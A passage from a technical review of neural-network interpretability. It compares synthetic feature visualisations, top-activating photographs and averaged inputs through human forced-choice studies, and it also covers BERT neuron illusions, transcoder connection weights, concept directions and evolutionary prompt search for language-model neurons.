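Some of the resemblance in V4 may come from the procedure. The search adjusted only the phases of the image's Fourier components and fixed their magnitudes at the average for photographs, so the result had to share some statistics with photographs. The V4 twins also contained a robustly trained ResNet50, and robust training tends to make gradient-based images look more natural. The independent V4 model, which had a different architecture, also ranked the images highly, but it didn't generate images of its own. The V1 search adjusted the pixels directly, so the agreement there is less likely to come from these constraints.

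### Would the best photographs make a good average?

Karantzas and colleagues also used the rendered scenes to measure how similar a neuron's top ten images were to one another. They used DreamSim, a model trained to match human similarity judgements. The top images were significantly more alike than random images for 293 of 315 graded V1 neurons and for all 168 graded V4 neurons. The ten least activating images were also alike for most neurons.

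Images that DreamSim rates as similar may not have a sharp average, because it can rate two images as similar even if their pixels don't line up. In V1, a neuron's top ten images often had edges at the same angle but in different positions, which a pixel-by-pixel average would blur. A researcher could see the neuron's preference by looking at the images separately but miss it in their average.

The least activating images also show why one image may not be enough to describe a unit. For a unit with a single filter and inputs of fixed length, the least activating input is exactly the negative of the most activating one. A simulated simple cell behaved in much the same way, as its most and least activating photographs had stripes at the same angle but with light and dark in different places. The real neurons' least activating images differed from their most activating ones in other ways, including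 angle, texture and stripe width. Neither an average input nor a maximising one would show what suppresses such a neuron.

Even together, the most and least activating images only partly account for responses to ordinary images. For graded V4 neurons, an image's similarity to these two extremes explained 23% of the variance in the twin's predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. For V4 neurons that respond to few images, the extremes explained 13%, nearly all of it from the most activating images.

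Most of these results concern the twins. The researchers compared the twins' predictions for test photographs with recorded responses, and the photograph with the highest predicted response usually ranked high in the recordings too. But they did not show the synthesised images to the animals. For V4, the experiment by Willeke and colleagues provides some evidence of how neurons respond to such images, although it tested only the most exciting ones.

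### The same comparison on artificial units

A digital twin's output is a unit in an artificial network, so the comparison between searching and screening works equally well for hidden units in a classifier. It would also be easier there because it would need no recording or fitting. Researchers have done more to test which pictures help people, as *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) does, than to measure how similar the pictures are.

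Geirhos and colleagues discuss what such a comparison could establish. They had found that a classifier processes maximising inputs and photographs differently in most of its layers. The most activating photographs would not show this difference, since they are photographs, but one could still build a network in which a unit's top photographs have little to do with what usually activates it. If a maximising input and the top photographs look alike, the match is evidence about the unit's strongest responses. Learning how the unit responds the rest of the time requires looking at inputs that activate it moderately.

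## Which kind of picture lets people predict a unit's response?

A picture of a hidden unit should help people predict how the unit will respond to new inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They compared synthetic images, made with the activation maximisation method of Olah and colleagues, with the photographs that activate a unit most.

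### The forced-choice test

The units came from the classifier Inception-V1. Each was a feature map (another name for a channel), and its activation was the average over all positions, before the ReLU. A trial went like this:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the feature map strongly and nine that activate it least. All 18 are synthetic or all are photographs.
2. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the feature map's range of activations.
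3. The participant picks the one that should activate the feature map more, says how confident they are, and learns the right answer.

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The first experiment tested ten people who knew such networks on 45 feature maps from nine layers. The second tested 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, on 80 feature maps from five of those layers, and also varied the number of reference images.

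| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without any reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to chance. Assuming that a person either knows the answer or guesses, 82% correct with synthetic images means knowing it in 64% of trials, and 92% correct with photographs means knowing it in 84%. Synthetic images therefore help people predict the unit's response, but photographs help more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

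Laypeople did about as well as experts. Feature maps that the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret were only slightly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones. Photographs helped more than synthetic images on average, but not for every feature map. For one, four of ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine of ten with photographs, and for another it was the other way round.

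### Does the test favour photographs?

One objection is that the two new images are photographs, so photographic references resemble them more. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That seems fair if the aim is prediction, but using only photographs limits what the test can show about what causes a unit to respond. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs' eyes. The reference photographs show whole dogs, and the right answer is probably another photograph of a dog. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit detects dogs, or even the lawns around them, will usually choose correctly. A synthetic image of just an eye would show more accurately what the unit responds to, but it could help participants less on this test.

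The synthetic images also activated the feature maps about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search early, at the photographs' level of activation, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable. This makes the two kinds of picture hard to compare at equal activation.

Participants can also choose correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show maize and one of the new photographs does too, the other must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a network that divides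 an image into patches and relates them to one another.

Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because photographs also did better when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. But elimination does make scores for different networks hard to compare. In an earlier experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its baseline, while ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own.

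### Does synthesis isolate causes?

Olah and colleagues favour activation maximisation because it can separate the features that cause a unit to respond from those that merely occur alongside them. If people can tell these apart in a synthetic image, they should be able to predict how the unit's response will change when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that prediction. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered by a flat colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Each of the five groups of 50 participants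 saw different references.

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Top-activating photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Seeing references of any kind helped, but no kind helped significantly more than another. The group without references scored above 50% because people can guess that covering the main object matters. A rule that always keeps the main object visible scores 63%, as does one that covers the area with the least contrast.

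These results don't support the defenders, but they are only weak evidence against them. The square covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, so it often can't separate an eye from the face around it. The uncertainty in each group's score was 3 to 5 percentage points, enough to hide a modest advantage. Participants given the blurred photographs could see which patch mattered most in nine other images, yet they did no better than the rest. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants. All this suggests the task is hard even for someone who has a good picture of the cause.

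*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 174 participants and newer synthetic images, including some from MACO. The type of picture did significantly affect how often people chose correctly. One group saw no pictures, so part of that effect may come from seeing any picture at all. The units were output units, which already stand for named classes, so the result may not apply to hidden units.

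Isolating what activates a unit is different from helping people predict its responses. A synthetic image could contain exactly what drives a unit and still mean little to the person looking at it. Photographs can help people predict responses because they also show what accompanies the cause, much as a pattern can be easier than a filter to recognise in typical inputs. The forced-choice scores show that synthetic images are less useful for guessing responses to photographs, but not that the search failed to isolate what activates the unit.

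### Larger networks and less extreme images

Larger networks have more room to give each feature its own unit, which could make their units easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by applying the forced-choice test to nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. About 30 people judged each of 767 units, giving more than 130,000 responses in total.

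With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network, and they did no better for any network than for GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network on which the researchers tried both. Synthetic images for a robustly trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those for the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful for the robust network.

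All these scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the new photographs are the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with the same references but less extreme new photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, where one image in a hundred activates the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references and fell nearly to chance with synthetic ones. They tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with photographic references, and accuracy fell further. Units that were easy to predict in the first version were not necessarily easy in the harder ones.

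The harder task might be unfair if moderately activating images formed a separate group with its own pattern. The researchers therefore checked how activations were distributed and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This only partly addresses the concern, because different patterns can cause the same activation. Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs behind lower activations often differ from the top ones, which suggests that this happens.

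### What can a maximum guarantee?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that these difficulties are inherent in the method. They recommend checking any new visualisation method by comparing how the network processes the method's pictures and real photographs, as they did for Inception-V1. A method can still be unreliable even if it passes this check.

They had already used their altered network to show that visualisations can mislead, and they then asked what even a perfect visualisation could guarantee. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an input x, with f(x) scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and each component of x also between 0 and 1. The visualisation consists of the unit's highest and lowest activations and an input that produces each. We want to use these to predict f(x) for some other x.

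The trivial strategy of guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations has an error of at most half the range. The theorem is that no rule for turning visualisations into predictions can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any such rule, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. This remains true if we know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its activation only rises as the inputs rise. In these cases we can't be sure whether f(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation.

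Activation maximisation can produce identical visualisations for two units that respond very differently to other inputs. For example, two units might each have brightness as their only input, with activations that rise continually from 0 at brightness 0 to 1 at brightness 1. The first unit's activation rises slowly to 0.01 at brightness 0.99, then steeply to 1. The second unit's activation rises steeply to 0.99 at brightness 0.01, then slowly to 1. Both units are easy to build from ReLUs. Their visualisations are identical because both activations peak at brightness 1, but at brightness 0.5 the activations are 0.005 and 0.995.

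With more than one input, the theorem rules out a guarantee even for linear units. Consider

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The units f and g are both highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), with the same activations there, but at (1, 0) f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. Knowing a unit's highest and lowest points therefore isn't always enough to predict its response to other inputs. Whether it is enough depends on which inputs the search allows. If the search fixes the input's length, as Erhan and colleagues did, the maximising input of a linear unit is its filter, and the highest and lowest activations determine the filter's scale and the bias, so the visualisation would describe the unit completely. Fixing the length doesn't guarantee this for a unit with nonlinearities below it.

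The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained units may be much easier to predict than it implies. The score of 82% shows that synthetic images help on average, at least for extreme photographs. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer top-activating photographs, because nine photographs show the activation at only nine points, and without further assumptions the unit could respond in any way to other images. The scores for less extreme photographs suggest that this missing information matters in practice for both kinds of picture.

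### Newer measures

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks so that participants could not succeed by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the response arose. They then either clicked where they expected the response in a new photograph or described what they thought caused it. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers.

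The study tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single hidden units. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary classifier scored 86 and four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the lowest-scoring network. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

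Everyone saw the same three kinds of material, so the experiment doesn't show which kind helped. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features were significantly easier to interpret when people saw the most activating patch and class as well as the whole image. In blind ratings, the middle layers were harder to interpret than the early and late ones. Synthetic images have also improved. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's pictures did best in a choice test they ran themselves, although VITAL also draws on top-activating photographs.

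Other researchers are trying to measure interpretability without human participants. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear the common theme of a set of examples is and whether the set contains several themes, and compares the results with human judgements. In the most extensive attempt, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel gave the forced-choice test to a program. For each of the two new images, the program uses DreamSim to compute the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The larger the difference between the two images' results, the more confident the choice.

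The program's scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. A perfect program would reach only about 0.82, because the human scores contain sampling noise. The researchers then used the program to pick out units that should be especially easy or hard, and the results from 236 new participants matched its predictions. Applied to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the program gave lower scores to networks that were better at classifying. The study of nine networks had found no such trend with photographs as references.

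A measure of visual similarity can stand in for people in the forced-choice test, so it is possible to do well by matching new images to the references without working out what drives the unit. The program also uses the weakly activating references, so the same objection about elimination applies to its scores.

### Nobody tested averages

The photographs in these experiments are top-activating examples, shown one by one. Borowski and colleagues drew theirs from the 200 most activating of 50,000 photographs. None of these studies showed participants a conditional expected input, so we cannot tell from the results whether people predict a unit's response better from an average or from a maximising input.

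A simple average would probably do worse than nine separate photographs, because a person can spot a pattern that appears in a different place in each photograph, but averaging would blur it. Averages of aligned crops, such as the Neuron Feature, might do much better. A fair test would compare one average with one photograph and one synthetic image, since nine reference images help more than one. It should also include moderately activating photographs, where the other two kinds of picture did poorly. An average weighted by activation includes such inputs, so it might help there.

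The program comes closest to such a test. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers, and its similarity between two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. If q is the list for a new image and e₁ to e_K are the lists for the references, all scaled to length 1, the average similarity is

(1/K) Σ q·eₖ = q · ((1/K) Σ eₖ).

The program therefore in effect compares each new image with an average of the references, using DreamSim's lists of numbers instead of pixels. It closely matches people's scores, which suggests that such an average keeps much of the information people use to choose. But people can't see a pattern in a list of numbers, and it is still unknown whether they could use a pixel average in the same way.

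## What takes the place of an average input when the input is text?

Photographs can be averaged because each one is a list of brightnesses. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Every token has a number, but the numbers are only labels, so their average has no useful meaning. If "cat" is token 200 and "law" is token 400, their average is 300, which might be the number for "purple".

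To get a meaningful average of text, one can represent each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the token that occurs and 0 for the rest. One then aligns the texts on the token at which the unit is active, much as one crops photographs to the window that activated a unit. Averaging the lists at each position shows how often each token occurs there when the unit is active. Subtracting each token's overall frequency removes words such as "the", which are common everywhere.

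This table is the conditional expected input, but it isn't a text. Suppose a unit is on equally often for "hot dog" and "cold beer". The table then has "hot" and "cold" at 50% each in the first position, and "dog" and "beer" at 50% each in the second. A unit that is on equally often for "hot beer" and "cold dog" would have the same table. Counting pairs of tokens would distinguish the two units, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and most of them would never occur in a sample.

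The other option is to average the vectors that enter the unit. A language model turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds to the vector at each position. A neuron in a later layer multiplies one of these vectors by its weights, as a first-layer unit in an image network does with pixels. The average vector when the neuron is active is therefore easy to compute, but it is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read as text.

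### Top examples and the middle range

Researchers mostly read examples of text that activate a unit. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they increasingly study the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a layer. *ContextBench* (2025) describes these features as a more precise target than neurons because each ideally corresponds to a single concept.

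Anthropic's researchers use a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, a transcoder, whose features reproduce what a layer computes instead of the vector it receives. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, display each feature with the passages that activate it most and with further passages at levels between the maximum and zero. Shading marks the activation at every token. (For these features, an activation is the value after the nonlinearity.)

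A hypothetical feature shows why the lower activation levels matter. It is active on 10,000 tokens in a large collection of text, most strongly on "king" and "queen" in writing about chess.

| Activation | Average | Tokens | Chess | Royal families | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 | 1,900 | 300 | 1,500 | 100 |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 8,000 | 400 | 2,400 | 5,200 |

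The top 20 examples are all about chess, but most of the middle range is about royal families. Chess accounts for 8% of the tokens that activate the feature, or 15% if each token is weighted by its activation. The corresponding figures for royal families are 39% and 54%. Showing ten examples from each of the three activation levels reveals both meanings but distorts their shares, because roughly 12 of the 30 examples would be about chess. Estimating an average from these examples also requires the number of tokens at each level.

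A real feature's top examples alone can also fail to explain its part in a particular sentence. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, one active feature responded more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, describe a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". Almost everything that raises its activation above 5 is a phrase of this kind, while many other prompts produce activations up to 5. For a second neuron, even the highest activations came from a mix of text, including words like "modules", list numbers such as "2:" and the word "depending". Reading only the top examples therefore works for some neurons but not others, and one can't tell which without also reading examples with lower activations.

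Sampling is unnecessary when the domain is small enough to test every input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation as a grid, with one number along each side. The grid describes the feature completely on these prompts. Diagonal stripes mean the feature depends on the sum, and a regular lattice means it depends on the final digits.

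### One neuron, four collections of text

The examples also depend on where the text comes from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

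The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked what a song means. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and reported events, and those from novels described characters pulling something out of a pocket or a case. Each set of examples suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common.

To measure how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the vector space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average, but that average is rough because the results cover only 25 sets for neurons.

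Pooling the collections would not solve the problem. For a given neuron and pair of collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the ten highest activations in the pooled pair would all come from one collection, so the other meaning would be missed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of the vectors. Each collection occupies its own region, so the furthest points in any direction differ between collections. Similar sentences lie close together, so those furthest points tend to resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. Unusual sentences also contribute. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest supplied 48% of all the top examples, although the effect remained after the researchers removed them.

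They also used token counts, which cover the whole range of activations. They sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, cut the list into fifths, and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-token pairs would show such a trend. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% did, but only 1.9% did in all four.

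Some of these trends probably hold across collections. About 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four collections, whereas less than 0.1% would if the trends were unrelated. But over 90% of the trends in any one collection were missing from at least one of the others. This may overstate how much the neurons' meanings change, because a token that occurs 100 times has only about 20 occurrences in each fifth, so chance alone can interrupt a weak trend.

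### Averaging over other features

A feature's input is easier to read when it is described in terms of other features instead of tokens or raw vectors. Each of those features has examples and usually a label, so an average input can be written as a list such as "board games 2, tax law 0". Ameisen and colleagues use such an average to correct the connections between features.

In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the vector at one layer through a set of weights called its encoder. If the weighted sum exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation, and otherwise the activation is 0. The feature then adds multiples of other vectors, its decoders, to the outputs of that layer and the later ones. The direct connection from a source feature i to a later target feature j is the virtual weight

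Vᵢⱼ = (sum of i's decoders for the layers before j) · (j's encoder).

Multiplying this weight by i's activation gives the amount that i adds directly to j's sum.

With millions of features sharing the same vectors, nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Many large weights connect features that are never active together in real text, so the weights have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that leads the model to name a game, many of the largest virtual weights made little sense. They therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

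corrected weight = Vᵢⱼ × E[aⱼaᵢ] / E[aⱼ],

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is the average over a large amount of text. The fraction has the same form as Σ rᵢxᵢ / Σ rᵢ, the activation-weighted average used for images. It is the target's conditional expected input, with the source's activation in place of a pixel. The corrected weight thus combines a filter, which determines what the source would contribute if it were active, with an average of how active it is.

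The following invented numbers for a game-naming target show what the correction does.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Tax law | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| English prose | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cooking | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the connection from tax law, which has the largest virtual weight but never occurs with the target. Many more of the real feature's connections made sense when sorted by corrected weight. But the correction also raises "English prose", whose virtual weight is tiny, to half the strength of "board games". Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and conclude that the correction does more than remove interference and makes the weights depend heavily on the activation statistics.

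They also note that the method handles inhibition badly, and the last row suggests why. If the cooking feature always switches the target off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is 0, as it would be if they weren't connected. The formula also leaves out influence that passes through attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text.

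An alternative is to leave the weights uncorrected and study only features that occur in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable.

### Encoders, decoders and concept directions

The encoder of a sparse-autoencoder feature is a filter, because the feature multiplies its input by the encoder to compute its activation. The decoder is close to a pattern. Training chooses the decoders so that the sum of all features, each multiplied by its activation, reproduces the input x with the smallest squared error. If the activations f stay fixed, the best decoders are the columns of

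cov(x, f) Σ_f⁻¹,

where Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the formula that Haufe and colleagues derived for several patterns at once. In practice, the decoders depart from it somewhat because training also penalises having too many active features.

For example, suppose a layer's vectors are sums of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder that detects only the first feature is (1, −0.75), since its product with (1, 0) is 1 and its product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. The first feature's decoder is (1, 0). If the second feature is active half of the time when the first is, and both have activation 1 when active, the average input for the first is (1.3, 0.4). The encoder is 37 degrees from the decoder. The average is 17 degrees from the decoder on the other side, because it includes part of the second feature.

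A transcoder's decoder shows what a feature adds to a layer's output, so it isn't a pattern in the feature's own input. To find that pattern, one would have to average the input vectors separately.

Researchers face the same choice when they start from a concept and look for its direction. They record a layer's activations for one set of inputs that contain the concept and another set that don't. They can then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights, which are a filter, or subtract one set's mean activations from the other's. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that the difference of means is the pattern for a yes-or-no label.

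They compared the two directions in image classifiers, using concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of skin. The change in activations when the timestamp is added gives the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and for all three datasets tested, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the classifier's weights separated the two sets of images better.

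The difference of means has less of an advantage with concepts that occur naturally in photographs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested 148 such concepts, including cars and dogs, in ResNet50. With 10 training examples, the classifier direction and the difference of means were almost identical, probably because so few examples contain too little information for a classifier to learn what to cancel. With 50 examples the directions differed, but both still depended heavily on the background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for the classifier direction and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means, compared with 50% for guessing.

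In another test, they trained a classifier only on images that an earlier classifier had wrongly labelled as containing the concept. The new classifier still recognised the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary training. So a direction can separate two sets of examples well and still mainly represent what accompanies the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that more data improved the classifiers but not the differences of means. If 99 of 100 photographs of cars include a road, one car without a road hardly changes the average. Pahde and colleagues probably got better results because they had inserted the concepts into the images or varied the rest of the image at random, so fewer other features tended to appear with the concept. Both experiments used image networks, but the arithmetic is the same for a language model's vectors. A difference of means between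 polite and rude messages would also include the topics people tend to be rude about.

### Searching for a prompt

Activation maximisation is harder with text because there is nothing between two neighbouring tokens. One can run gradient ascent on the vectors that represent the tokens, but the result usually matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation. Thompson and colleagues therefore search among real tokens. They score a prompt t of n tokens by

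a(t) + (λ/n) log p(t),

where a(t) is the unit's activation and p(t) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. The second term is a fluency penalty, which has the same role as an image prior in a search for pictures. Without it, the search returns gibberish.

Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and assign eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
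2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every possible token at every position. This estimates how much each replacement would raise the score.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by one of these candidates.
4. Run all 256 new prompts through the model. For each value of λ, keep the prompt with the highest score.
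5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, so that the search can leave a dead end.

The gradient only narrows the choice of replacement tokens, because it describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The algorithm therefore has to test the candidates by running them through the model.

Two of the prompts found for the "example" neuron show how λ affects the result. One is ordinary English ending in "so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy (the average −log p per token) of 3.48. The other is mostly fragments and symbols before the word "example", with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The average cross-entropy of 12-token pieces of the Pile, a large collection of training text, is 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The first prompt scores higher if λ is above (10.16 − 7.34)/(8.16 − 3.48)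 ≈ 0.60, and the second if λ is below it. Keeping a prompt for each value of λ lets the researcher see both.

Thompson and colleagues compared the optimised prompts for this neuron with the 64 examples that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. They also included misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if". The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to see in ordinary text because people seldom write two of these phrases in a row.

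For 50 random directions in each of seven layers, the search reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens when it could return any prompt, but the scan did slightly better among fluent prompts (those with a cross-entropy below 6). Much of what the search adds is therefore unlike normal text, which makes it more useful for anticipating how a model might react to strange inputs than for describing what a unit usually does.

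The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, each starting from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could miss the neuron's main pattern. Each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Running the search once for each feature of a transcoder with 10 million features would take over 60 years on that processor. By contrast, one scan of a dataset can find top examples for thousands of features at once.

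*ADAPT* (2026) reports that EPO carries over well to sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and produces "moderately interpretable" prompts. It also describes a variant, EPO-Assist, that periodically uses a large language model to add new variations of the current prompts to the search. This may help with a weakness that Thompson and colleagues identified. A search that changes one token at a time rarely gets from one two-token word to another, because replacing either token alone usually produces nonsense. A language model can replace the whole word in one step.
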